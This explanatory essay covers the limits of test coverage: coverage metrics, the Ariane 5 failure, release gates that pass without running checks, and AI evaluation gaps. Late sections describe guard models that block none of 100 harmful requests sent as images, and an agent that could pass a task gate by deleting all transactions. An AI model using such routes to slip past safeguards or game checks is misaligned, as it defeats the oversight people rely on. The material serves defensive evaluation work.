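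Developers can save money by measuring coverage on the simple version, even if they don't intend to cheat. Short, named steps are often easier to read, so a programmer might write the code that way just by following ordinary style advice. Gay and colleagues recommend measuring MC/DC on the complex version, whichever version the company installs. A tool can do the substitution, so programmers could keep the readable version for their own work. I expect resistance from anyone paying for the tests, because the complex versions needed between about two and seventeen times as many tests.

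### Better coverage or just more tests

Larger sets of tests usually run more code and also catch more faults, so coverage and fault detection can rise together even if coverage contributes nothing. To study this problem, in 2014 Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes drew 31,000 test suites (sets of tests) at random from the existing tests of five large Java programs. They compared each suite's coverage with its mutation score, the share of deliberately inserted faults it detected. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutation score was low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage did not predict the score better than simple ones.

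Part of the result depends on how the score treats code that a suite never runs. The 2014 study used two versions of the score, as Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) explain in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* The raw score is the share of all mutants that a suite catches, and the normalised score counts only the mutants in code that the suite runs. If a program has 100 mutants and a suite runs 60 of them and catches 45, the suite's raw score is 45% and its normalised score is 75%. A suite can't catch a mutant that it never runs, so some correlation between coverage and the raw score is almost automatic. With suite size held constant, coverage correlated moderately with the raw score but only weakly with the normalised score. This suggests that suites with higher coverage caught more mutants mainly because they ran more of them.

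Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, dispute how earlier studies handled test suite size. They argue that size should be treated as a covariate rather than a confounding variable, meaning an outside factor that creates a misleading link between coverage and fault detection. The statistical comparison would then account for size without experimenters having to hold it fixed.

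Suppose a developer sees that no test runs a certain function, writes a test for it and finds a bug. Coverage and fault detection have both improved, but the suite has also grown by one test. A comparison restricted to suites of equal size therefore excludes this step, although finding untested code is the main use of a coverage tool. However, a test chosen in some other way might have found just as many bugs, in which case the improvement was not due to coverage.

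Whether to hold suite size constant therefore depends on the decision. Someone who inherits two suites, one with 50% coverage and one with 90%, can reasonably guess that the second catches more faults, whatever the reason. A manager choosing which hundred tests to add next needs a comparison between equal numbers of tests, like the one between generated and random tests.

### Tests written by language models

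Zhao and colleagues revisited the dispute using tests written by AI. They used real bugs from open-source Java programs, with a faulty and a repaired version of the code for each bug. Eleven language models, two of which ran both with and without extended reasoning, wrote 101,123 tests for 318 methods (small units of a program). A set of tests counted as detecting a bug if at least one test passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one.

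The researchers calculated correlations in three ways. The first used tests that the models had written from the repaired code. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

- With the tests from all the models pooled, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was between 0.19 and 0.48, depending on the coverage measure.
- Among tests from a single model, it was typically below 0.2.
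- Between models, using one average for each of the 13 model settings, it was 0.62 for statement coverage and 0.86 for branch coverage (the share of branches that tests take).

Suite size made little difference. With ten tests for every method, the correlation between models for branch coverage was still 0.86. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the suites were built differently from those in the 2014 study, where the experimenters chose a size and filled each suite from a pool, so larger suites covered more behaviour. A language model writes as many tests as a method seems to need, so a longer suite may just mean that the method is more complicated.

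The high correlation between models is based on 13 data points. It may also reflect general ability, since a model that is good at reaching obscure branches is probably also good at working out the right answers. On this evidence, branch coverage could help someone choose between models, but would be a poor way to judge whether a particular suite is good enough.

Coverage may not remain useful even for comparing models that generate tests. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) tried ten configurations of newer models with four prompts on 100 Python classes. Coverage was at or near its maximum for every combination of model and prompt, so it could not distinguish them. Mutation scores differed slightly, with the ten configurations averaging between 90.2% and 96.2%. The configurations differed more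 in whether their tests ran at all.

When the models in Zhao's study worked from the faulty code, which is when testing matters most, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection, even between models. For example, one method was supposed to compare two pieces of text but wrongly treated them as different if the program stored them in different formats. A model given the repaired code wrote a test that checked that the two texts matched, but when given the faulty code it wrote one that checked that they didn't. Both tests run the relevant code, but the second passes because of the bug and would fail if somebody fixed it. The valve test with an expected value of 90 degrees had the same flaw.

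### Code that tests run but do not check

A test needs an input and a check, usually called an assertion, that compares the result with the right answer. Coverage measures only which code the input causes to run, so it can stay the same even if someone deletes every assertion.

Researchers introduced checked coverage to deal with this. It counts code only if the code influences a value that an assertion checks. They originally determined this by tracing how values depend on one another. Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, use a more direct method based on mutation. For each branch that the tests take, their tool forces the program to take the opposite branch and reruns the tests that reached that point. The original branch counts as checked if a previously passing test then fails and the tool can attribute the failure to the change.

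They applied the tool to eleven open-source Java projects with 51,382 possible branch outcomes, of which the tests covered 32,944, or 64.1%. Of the covered outcomes,

- 79.8% were checked;
- 18.2% could be reversed without any test failing, although the reversal changed what the program did;
- 2.0% gave no clear result.

Tests that fully covered a method could still miss faults in it. Among 2,609 methods with every branch outcome covered, a third had at least one outcome that could be reversed without making a test fail. In one method that produces a text description, the tests covered all eight outcomes, but seven could be reversed because the tests checked only that the description existed and began with the right words.

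The 18.2% is not an estimate of how many bugs the tests would miss. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 of these cases. In eight, the reversal made no difference to any result that mattered, for example because the branch was only a shortcut. In eleven, the tests would have needed a different input to catch the change. In two, the existing tests produced a visible difference that no assertion checked. The last case was an artefact of the measurement. Adding assertions to existing tests would therefore have helped in only a few cases.

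A second experiment gives the clearest evidence that fault detection can fall while coverage stays the same. The researchers switched off more and more of the assertions but left the inputs alone, so the tests ran exactly the same code. They measured detection with kinds of planted error that the tool does not use itself, to avoid judging it by its own changes. In a library for processing command lines, the share of errors caught fell from 90.6% with all assertions on to 48.6% with all of them off. In a library for validating data, it fell from 73.8% to 21.6%. Detection fell in all eleven projects but never reached zero, mainly because some errors crash the program and make a test fail without any assertion.

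In every project, planted errors also went undetected more often at places in the code controlled by an unchecked branch than at places controlled by a checked one. The difference in the share of places with undetected errors ranged from 12.4 to 54.7 percentage points, though some projects had only a handful of such places.

### Neuron coverage

Structural coverage of code reveals little about a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same arithmetic and the network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned in training. Some researchers therefore tried to measure coverage of neurons, the units in a network that each output a number for each input.

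Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, a different group from the one that studied suite size, describe the main versions. The first, from 2017, counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If 700 of a network's 1,000 neurons do so, neuron coverage is 70%. Later versions

- divide the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into sections, often 1,000, and count how many sections the tests reach;
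- count neurons whose outputs go outside that range, or only those that go above it;
- count neurons that are at some point among the most active in their layer.

There is also a version inspired by MC/DC, which looks at whether a change in one neuron affects a neuron in the next layer.

The papers that introduced the 2017 version and several of its successors won awards at major conferences. Early experiments seemed encouraging because coverage rose when researchers added adversarial inputs, which are altered to make a network give wrong answers. But these experiments, like earlier work on software tests, did not account for the size of the test set. Chen and colleagues showed the effect of size with an image classifier and a metric that counts sections. Coverage was 58.53% with 5,000 ordinary images. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images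 instead raised it to 64.50%.

The researchers then compared test sets of equal size that contained different proportions of adversarial inputs. They tested 29 combinations of network, dataset and method of generating adversarial inputs, using nine network-dataset pairs that covered images, speech and driving. If coverage were a good measure, sets with more adversarial inputs should have had higher coverage. For the metric that counts sections, the correlation was at least moderate and positive in only one combination, weak and positive in six, statistically insignificant in nine and negative in thirteen. The best of the five neuron metrics, which counts neurons that go above their training range, had at least a moderate positive correlation in five combinations. The researchers explain that adversarial inputs mostly fall in the same regions as ordinary ones, so these metrics can't distinguish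 them.

An alternative called surprise coverage did better. It measures how differently a network responds to test inputs than to its training data, and one version had at least a moderate positive correlation for five of the nine pairings. However, users have to choose how surprising an input can be before they discard it as irrelevant, and they had no guidance on where to set this limit. Lowering the limit enough to exclude the top tenth of values changed one correlation from 0.71 to −0.86.

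These findings undermine neuron coverage as evidence that a network has been tested thoroughly. They come from networks from 2020 or earlier, and they do not rule out a better metric or a use for one in large language models. Anyone who cites neuron coverage as evidence that a current model is safe should first show that it predicts that model's failures after controlling for the number of test inputs.

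Neuron coverage also gives testers less guidance than code coverage does in aviation, where engineers can usually trace an untested line of code to a requirement. A neuron whose output never exceeds 0.5 usually has no requirement attached to it, so finding one gives testers little idea of what to test next.

### What a coverage figure can support

Low coverage is stronger evidence of poor testing than high coverage is of good testing. If tests never run the code that handles a failed sensor, they can't show that it works, whether or not coverage correlates with finding faults. The HETE-2 engineers got most of the value of measuring coverage from finding gaps like this.

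High coverage supports the claim that the tests ran most of the code, but a claim that they would catch errors there needs separate evidence, such as a mutation score or the results of reversing branches. In the projects that Rahman and colleagues studied, requiring tests to detect reversed branches lowers the figure from 64.1% of all branch outcomes to 51.1%. Mutation scores also have limits. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which the correlation between mutation scores and real bug detection largely vanished once suite size was held constant, but Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which mutants tracked real faults better than statement coverage did.

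Coverage of 95% is better evidence when engineers wrote the tests from the requirements than when a tool generated them to maximise coverage. Comparing coverage between two programs, or between two versions of one program, is unreliable if one has simpler decisions than the other.

For an AI safeguard, delivering a request to a classifier is the nearest equivalent of running a line of code. A developer can also plant known harmful requests in each channel of the real system and count how many the safeguard stops. This would test both whether requests reach the classifier and whether it recognizes them as harmful, although planted requests, like mutants in software testing, may be easier to catch than real ones.

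## The unprotected variables of Ariane 5

Coverage tools showed the HETE-2 engineers gaps they had not noticed. The first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, broke up in flight because of a gap that its engineers had found, analysed and agreed to leave.

Flight 501 lifted off from Kourou, in French Guiana, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, the launcher veered off its path, broke up and exploded. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, estimates that the failure cost about 1.9 billion French francs ($370 million) and delayed the programme by a year.

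The European Space Agency and CNES, the French space agency, appointed an independent inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which reported within seven weeks. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) describes how searchers recovered both guidance units from the debris, investigators read their memories, and simulations using the flight's real trajectory reproduced the failure. The technical sequence is therefore well established, though experts still disagree about which part of it to call the cause.

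### The conversion that overflowed

An inertial reference system measures which way a launcher is pointing and how it is moving. Ariane 5 carried two, one active and one running alongside it as a backup. They sent their measurements to a main computer, which steered the launcher by swivelling the engine nozzles.

The software in each unit also had an alignment function, which worked out the unit's orientation while the launcher stood on the pad. One of its results was the horizontal bias, a number related to horizontal velocity that indicated how precise the alignment was. The program calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with an enormous range, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. On flight 501 the horizontal bias grew too large to fit, and the launcher broke up about two seconds later:

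1. At 36.7 seconds after the start of main engine ignition, the conversion failed in the backup unit. The program had no instructions for handling this error. The specification said that after any such "exception" the unit should report a failure, store the details and shut down its processor.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed for the same reason.
3. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It read diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data, and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
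4. The launcher swung until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. At about 39 seconds, aerodynamic forces pulled the boosters away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The flight did not need the calculation that failed. It was part of alignment, which works only while the launcher is standing still in a known position, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On earlier Ariane models the alignment function kept running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, so that the launch team could restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown that did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. On flight 501 the function was due to stop about ten seconds after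 the overflow.

### Four protected, three not

The engineers knew that conversions could fail. But protecting a conversion takes processing time, and they had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer. They analysed every operation that could raise an exception, found seven variables at risk of causing a conversion error, and protected four. They reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels jointly decided which variables to protect.

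The analysis therefore covered all the risky operations, while the protection covered four of the seven variables, or 57%. Neither figure shows that leaving three variables unprotected was a bad decision. If a quantity can't physically exceed 1,000, code to check whether it exceeds 32,767 wastes time and adds something else to test. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, defend the decision on these grounds, arguing that engineers need not check for a condition they have proved cannot happen.

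The engineers probably had not proved this. Lions reports no evidence that anyone used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, and the designers did not fully understand what values the horizontal bias might take if alignment continued after lift-off. Jézéquel and Meyer call the analysis right for Ariane 4, but the board's findings support only the claim that its conclusion was right. During the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight, the horizontal bias stayed below the limit with an adequate margin, and no unit of this type had failed in this way. The flight record would have been the same whether the engineers had calculated that margin or guessed it.

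### How the justification expired

Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start than Ariane 4, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the horizontal bias peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, less than a third of the limit. An engineer could reasonably call that margin large. If the value rises in proportion to horizontal velocity, the same code would produce 50,000 on Ariane 5 and overflow.

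Leaving the horizontal bias unprotected was safe only on certain trajectories, but nobody had limited the exemption to those trajectories. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' requirements and specification. The specification also didn't state the limit, so people who knew the trajectory could not have found the conflict by reading it. Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, argues that the decision to leave the variable unprotected was correct when the engineers made it, because their main concern was processor load, and became wrong when the requirements changed. On this view, risk management failed because nobody reviewed a risky decision as the project evolved.

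An exemption in an AI safeguard can become invalid in the same way. A developer might leave images out of a classifier's inputs because the model reads text in pictures too poorly to follow instructions hidden there. The next model may read such text well. The classifier and its coverage figure would not change, but the reason for the exemption would no longer hold. To catch this, the developer has to record the reason as a testable claim ("the model cannot follow instructions in images") and decide which changes, such as a new model, require another test. If the record reads only "images: low risk", a later engineer has little to recheck.

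### Why the backup did not help

A second unit protects well against random hardware faults, which are unlikely to disable both units on the same flight. It added no protection against the overflow, because it ran the same software and measured the same motion. More copies would not have helped, since, as Le Lann points out, a flight that triggers a design fault in one identical unit triggers it in all of them.

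The shutdown rule made this worse. Lions traces it to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Switching off a unit with a random fault is sensible because the other unit is probably fine. But here the rule switched off two healthy units because of one number in a function that the flight did not need. Leveson stresses in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that both computers shut down as their designers intended.

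Different software in the backup might have saved the flight, but a second team working from the same specification would still have had to make the unit shut down after any exception, and would have worked without the Ariane 5 trajectory data. That team might have chosen a larger number format or left the same variable unprotected. Le Lann argues that engineers should use identical units only if they can prove that the requirements and design contain no such faults, and should otherwise use units with different designs.

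### What reviewers and testers could see

The partners all knew of the decision to exempt some variables and did not hide it, but the source code contained no reference to the reasons for it. The board concluded that, given the amount of documentation in a project of this size, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review." Someone reading the code could find protected and unprotected conversions side by side, with nothing to show whether the difference was intentional.

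The project tested its flight control equipment in stages, with each stage meant to check what the previous one could not. Two of them could have exposed the fault:

- The supplier tested the inertial unit rigorously for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. It did not put the unit through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, mainly because the specification left the trajectory out. It could have done so by feeding in simulated acceleration signals while a turntable moved the unit.
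- Engineers then ran many simulations of complete flights, including abnormal trajectories and equipment failures. Much of the real equipment took part, but software models stood in for the inertial units. The original plan was to include the real units, and the project dropped it in 1992.

Only the first stage of testing used the real inertial unit, and it did not include the trajectory. The second stage added the trajectory, but none of the many simulated flights of the launcher ran the real inertial software.

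One of the engineers' arguments for the 1992 change was that the units should already count as fully qualified from the earlier stage. They also argued that the test signals would not be precise enough, that real equipment can't simulate its own failures, and that the simulator ran on a slower cycle than the units (6 milliseconds against 1). The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but still thought a less precise simulation with the real units would have been better, because a system test is also meant to check that everything works together.

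Measuring structural coverage would probably not have revealed the problem either, because the protection code was absent and any test with a small value would have covered the conversion itself.

The board made 14 recommendations. Several concern exemptions and the reasons for them:

- identify every implicit assumption that the code and its justification documents make about the values of quantities, and check the range of each variable;
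- tell reviewers explicitly about all restrictions on the use of a piece of equipment;
- put trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and test the complete system with as much real equipment as possible;
- give justification documents the same attention as code;
- bring in reviewers from outside the project, and have them consider the substance of arguments instead of checking that somebody carried out the verification.

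The last of these would have mattered here because the engineers had analyzed the seven variables, so a reviewer who checked only that the analysis existed would have approved it.

### Objections to blaming a missing check

Lions writes that the overflow did not by itself cause the loss, and that the decision to stop the processor was fatal. One more range check would not have saved the launcher if it had detected the excessive value and then followed the general rule for exceptions, because both units would still have shut down. The board therefore also recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data.

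Le Lann objects to treating the accident as a software error. In a later article, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, he argues that the alignment function should not have been running, and that only engineers who knew the whole launcher could have told the programmers so. Flights 502 and 503 flew with the function switched off after lift-off, so any repairs to its code were irrelevant to them. The objection is strong because switching off an unneeded function protects against every fault in it, including unlisted ones, without adding to the processor's load. However, this would not help with an unprotected variable in a function the flight needs.

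The calculation may have been obsolete even before Ariane 5. Ladkin (2005), in *Ariane notes*, draws on a paper by Colin O'Halloran, a member of the inquiry board. The original Ariane 4 unit used mechanical gyroscopes. Engineers later redesigned it around laser gyroscopes and rewrote the software, and the calculation that failed made little sense for the new design. Ladkin concludes that they had reused an old requirement rather than old code. O'Halloran cautions against hindsight, because it is unclear whether engineers at that stage of the Ariane 5 programme could have foreseen that rapid realignment would be useless.

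Jézéquel and Meyer blame reuse without a precise statement of the software's limits. They recommend writing these limits into the code as preconditions, or conditions that an input must satisfy, so that anyone reusing the code can check them. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts that this would have worked. Reviewers at the supplier would still have lacked Ariane 5's trajectory, and might not have questioned a decision that all the partners had accepted. The sample precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer printed would also have missed the fault, because it tests a number that is already an integer, and flight 501 failed while converting a number to an integer. Garlington has more confidence in an integrated system test.

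Garlington's objection is weaker against the board's proposal. A limit written only in the source code might have stayed with the supplier, but the board wanted all restrictions on use presented to a qualification review that included the lead contractor, whose site had hosted the simulations of Ariane 5's trajectory.

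## A release gate that passed without running its checks

The Ariane 5 engineers knew which variables they had left unprotected. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026), by contrast, describes a software project where nobody noticed for about two weeks that the checks had stopped running.

A release gate is an automated step that tests each new version of a program and blocks it if something is wrong. The gate in this case tested a system that searches stored sensor readings for particular conditions, and each check compared what the system detected with what it should have detected. On the run that Jeon examined, the gate finished in 48 seconds and reported PASS, but the part meant to confirm that the system raises no false alarms had run neither of its two checks. Another part, which looked for inconsistencies, had run six of its eight.

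### How the checks dropped out

The failure passed through five steps:

1. The pipeline waited for one data store to be ready before testing began, but it had no such wait for another. That store was still uninitialised and answered "not found".
2. The step that loads data caught this error, turned it into a warning and carried on.
3. Every check that needed the store failed to run, and the gate recorded it as unavailable, with no result.
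4. The gate counted violations among the checks that had produced a result. It never compared the number of results with the number of checks.
5. A separate rule asked whether the results were consistent, and it treated "no answer" as "no inconsistency".

Each step is reasonable on its own. For example, recording a check as unavailable is accurate if it could not run. But before counting violations, the gate removed the cases that would have shown the problem. The only outward sign was the short running time, which developers usually welcome.

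### Why an empty set passes

The rule that counted violations amounted to this:

```
results = outcomes of the checks that produced one
violations = number of results that show a violation
if violations == 0: PASS
```

The gate blocks a release if any check reports a violation, but it passes if no check produces a result, because there are no violations to count. For example, if there were 100 checks and all of them crashed, the gate would still pass.

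The consistency rule had the same flaw in another form:

```
if there are no results: consistent = NO ANSWER
else: consistent = (every result is consistent)
if consistent != FALSE: PASS
```

"No answer" is not equal to "false", so an empty set passes here too. A programmer can make the same mistake without a special value for missing answers. Python has a built-in function that tests whether every item in a list is true, and it returns True for an empty list, as Real Python's *all()* documents. This follows the usual convention in logic, where "every check succeeded" is true if there were no checks.

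Engineers who verify hardware designs call this a vacuous pass. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites a report by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new design, and that these passes always point to a real problem.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found vacuous passes in their own gates for deciding whether an AI agent has finished a task. One task was to repair accounts that did not balance. The gate checked that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An agent could satisfy both conditions by deleting all the transactions. The instructions to the agent forbade this, but the gate did not check for it. The repaired gate has a list of the original transactions and requires all of them to be present.

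Bhardwaj and colleagues counted 47 defects in gates that had passed review and shipped. In 34 of these, a gate accepted work it should have rejected.

### The repair

Jeon's repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release just as a violation does. In outline:

```
expected = number of checks in the definitions
evaluated = number of checks that produced a result
print evaluated, "of", expected
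if any result shows a violation: VIOLATION, block
else if evaluated < expected: UNABLE TO DETERMINE, block
else: PASS
```

The gate works out the expected number of results from the definitions of the checks, so the number rises automatically when someone adds a check. If a programmer had typed 8 into the code and a colleague later added a ninth check, the gate would have accepted eight results out of nine.

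The consistency rule used to pass unless the answer was false, and it now passes only if the answer is true. That change alone would not have caught the two missing consistency checks, because six consistent results out of six still give "true". Only comparing the number of results with the expected number reveals them.

The next build failed six of the eight checks, the same six that had been passing for two weeks. Builds passed again once the team had fixed the underlying problems and all eight checks ran.

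If a gate blocks whenever a check can't run, a brief outage can stop work on a good release. Jeon's gate is this strict only in the shared build system, so developers can still run it offline on their own machines. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a stricter filter for prompts to AI coding agents, which blocks a prompt if its classifier takes too long (10 seconds by default), returns something unreadable or can't be reached. The reasoning is that leaked data can't be recovered, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

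Some widely used tools do the opposite by default. On GitHub, where programmers store code and review changes, a team can require certain checks to pass before anyone merges a change. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, GitHub reports a skipped job as "Success", and the job doesn't prevent a merge even if the check is required. This makes sense when a team skips a job on purpose, perhaps because a change affects only the documentation. But GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* warns that when one job fails, GitHub skips any job that depends on it, and the skipped job may not block the merge. Teams can avoid this with a setting that makes the dependent job run even when the earlier job fails.

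CircleCI, which runs such jobs for GitHub users, chose differently. According to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, the company had planned to report skipped jobs as successes but decided not to report them at all, so that required checks must run and pass. A gate needs a way to distinguish a check that should have run but couldn't from one that doesn't apply, which a team can declare as an exemption.

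### What the repair left open

The repaired gate bases its verdict on whether each check ran, not on whether the system detected what it should have. It only prints the number of successful detections. Separate work later found that one detector was triggering by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. If that detector had stopped triggering, the printed count would have dropped from seven of seven to six of seven and the build would still have passed. Jeon notes that a simple threshold can't fix this, because some checks are supposed to detect nothing.

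Jeon is the only source for these events and has anonymised the system, so outsiders can't inspect it. The flaw is established only for the two rules that determined this run's result, because nobody listed all of the gate's rules. Anyone can reproduce the mechanism with the rules above, without having to trust Jeon's account.

*Silent Success* collects nine cases in which people or programs accepted weak evidence as proof of a stronger claim. Only two come from public projects, and Jeon both found those problems and submitted the fixes. The nine cases can't show how common the problem is, because there is no count of the systems that Jeon examined and found to be sound.

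### Testing a gate when nothing runs

Before changing the decision rule, Jeon moved it into a separate function so that tests could give it made-up results without a data store. Six of the eleven tests for the repaired function failed on the old code, all because the old rule passed an empty set of results.

Jeon recommends that every gate have a test in which none of its checks run. Developers are unlikely to find the flaw otherwise, because the old rule gave the right answer whenever every check produced a result, good or bad. The tests should also include a run with a single check missing, because a gate that rejected only an empty set of results would still have passed a release with six results out of eight.

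The expected number must also come from a source that the same fault can't reduce. Jeon's tool scanned changed files for words that might identify the anonymised system. It left out deleted files before counting, so when four files had changed it reported "three of three", which looked complete. It also ignored renamed files, so it passed a change consisting of one renamed file without scanning anything. An earlier fault made the tool pass whenever it skipped every file. Jeon read the code several times without noticing this fault and found it only by running the tool.

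Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, measured how well tests exercise a gate's ability to refuse. The gate was Hill's own program for verifying files of evidence, which had 112 statements that could reject a file. Hill disabled them one at a time and reran the tests, which detected the loss of 37 statements and still passed for the other 75. Fixing four faults that Hill had found by hand barely improved detection, to 39 out of 119 statements. Writing tests for the individual refusals raised it to 112 out of 119.

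These figures describe one program, and its author measured them. Hill also describes seven occasions during the study when the measuring tools reported success without measuring anything, including one perfect score.

### Shrinking denominators in AI evaluations

Evaluations of AI models can leave cases out of the denominator in the same way. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One task asked models to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability, and its score left out answers that the scoring program could not read. The program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, so the model scored 100%.

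Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%, which is no better a measure of what the model knows. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, settings and scoring, the model scored 70.9%. The verdict on the original run should have been "unable to determine".

Missing results are a particular problem in safety evaluations because the most sensitive items may be the ones that drop out. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used an AI model as a judge to score another model's answers. The judge refused to score two of the six safety items, whatever the answer was, so the average came from the other four. Eight earlier reports from the project had the same unmentioned gap. The researchers now print the number of scored items beside each average and list the judge's refusals.

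A third verdict, "could not run", doesn't help if the calculation then discards it. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their gates on 233 deliberately altered files. In 84 cases the gate returned "could not run", and the calculation left those cases out of the denominator, so the rate of wrongly accepted files looked perfect. The gates could in fact run, and they should have rejected those files as empty or malformed.

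An evaluator who is reporting a measurement rather than running a gate can give a range when some results are unreadable. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) estimates how often an AI judge changes its verdict because the material was rewritten. For one judge, 153 of 735 comparisons were unreadable. The rate is 7.6% if those are left out and 26.6% if they are all counted as changes.

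Sometimes an evaluator can show that the losses are unlikely to matter. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of AI behaviour, about 6% of the samples failed. The researchers traced over 95% of these failures to outside infrastructure from the error messages. The failures came in short bursts, apparently before the model had written anything, so they probably did not remove one kind of behaviour more than another.

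### Guards that run and guards that cover

Jeon distinguishes between whether a guard is running and what it can inspect. While anonymising the material for *Silent Success*, Jeon built a check to stop identifying words from entering the project's files. The check contained a list of those words, which was itself revealing, so Jeon moved the list to a private file. This removed it from the latest version of the project, but version control software keeps earlier versions, and Jeon had already uploaded one that contained the list. The check kept passing because it examined only new changes.

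Jeon found the list by searching the whole history, then deleted the online copy and started again from a clean version. It later emerged that the check's automatic trigger had never been switched on in Jeon's working copy and every earlier run had been manual. The check would not have detected the old version even with the trigger on, and searching the history would not have revealed that the trigger was off.

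A guard with excellent coverage may still not affect the decision that matters. Jeon (2026) tested this in *Empty Intersection* on the same anonymised system, where two routines relied on 32 rows of data to decide whether a repair had worked. The system had generated all 32 rows itself, so neither decision used a real observation. Jeon had proposed labelling every row by the source of its value. The original three labels fitted 36.1% of the 194,620 rows, and a fourth raised this to 98.4%. None of the 121,296 newly labelled rows was among the 32, so both decisions stayed the same.

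One of the routines would have checked the wrong rows even with perfect labels. It was meant to check 45 rows that the system had just written, but it sorted the data by date and read the eight latest rows. Nearly 70,000 other rows had later dates than the 45, so the routine reported success without reading any of the rows it was meant to check.

When Jeon made both routines accept only real observations, their verdicts changed from "pass" to "undetermined" because the data contained none. The study covers two decisions in one system and was conducted by the person who had proposed the labels. The labels may be useful for other purposes.

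Similarly, if an agent mostly reads web pages and a classifier doesn't receive those pages, running the classifier on more chat messages gives a company no new evidence for deciding whether to release the agent.

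## Guard models that see text but not images or sound

The release gate that Jeon examined passed because some of its checks had not run. A guard model can run on every request and still inspect none of the harmful content if that content is in a form the guard can't read. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *0%, 45%, or 99%* by sending the same harmful requests to guarded AI models both as typed text and as images of that text.

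### The same request as text and as an image

The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts for testing AI models. In the text condition, the model received the request as text with no image. In the image condition, it received an image of the same words on a plain background, and the only text was a fixed placeholder sentence. They did not disguise the words in either condition, so clever phrasing can't explain a guard's failure to react to the image.

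The researchers tried three guards. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 read only text, while GuardReasoner-VL reads text and images. If a guard classifies a request as unsafe, it returns a fixed refusal. Otherwise it passes the request to the model unchanged. They also tested both conditions on 100 ordinary harmless requests and 100 "hard" ones, which are harmless but look suspicious.

| Guard | Request sent as | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Hard harmless requests blocked (of 100) | Ordinary harmless requests blocked (of 100) |
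| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

The results on harmless requests show that the text-only guards don't judge images at all, whereas the results on harmful requests alone could also mean that they judge images badly. Discrimination, the rate at which a guard blocks harmful content minus the rate at which it blocks harmless content, is exactly zero for both text-only guards in the image condition. In text, measured against ordinary harmless requests, it is 87 percentage points for WildGuard and 80 for Llama Guard 3. GuardReasoner-VL scores 85 points in text and 88 in images.

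The zeros occurred because neither text-only guard accepts images, and the test software removed the image before calling them. Each guard received only the placeholder sentence, so it gave the same verdict 300 times. If that sentence had triggered a guard, the guard would have blocked all 300 requests. It would then have scored 100% on harmful images, but its discrimination would still have been zero.

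A guard that can't process an input needs a different fix from one that misclassifies it. Training WildGuard on more harmful text would not enable it to check images. A developer would need a guard that accepts images, or software that extracts the words from an image and passes them to the text guard. Zhang and colleagues did not test the second option. They also point out that an outsider testing a company's service can't tell whether its guard never received an image or received it and failed to react, so the experiment doesn't show that the private filters of large AI companies have this gap.

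Closing the gap also brings false alarms. A service that replaced WildGuard with GuardReasoner-VL would go from blocking no ordinary harmless images to blocking about 11% of them. Measured discrimination depends heavily on which harmless requests the tester chooses. GuardReasoner-VL's discrimination in text is 85 points with the ordinary requests and 23 with the hard ones.

### Separating the guard's refusals from the model's

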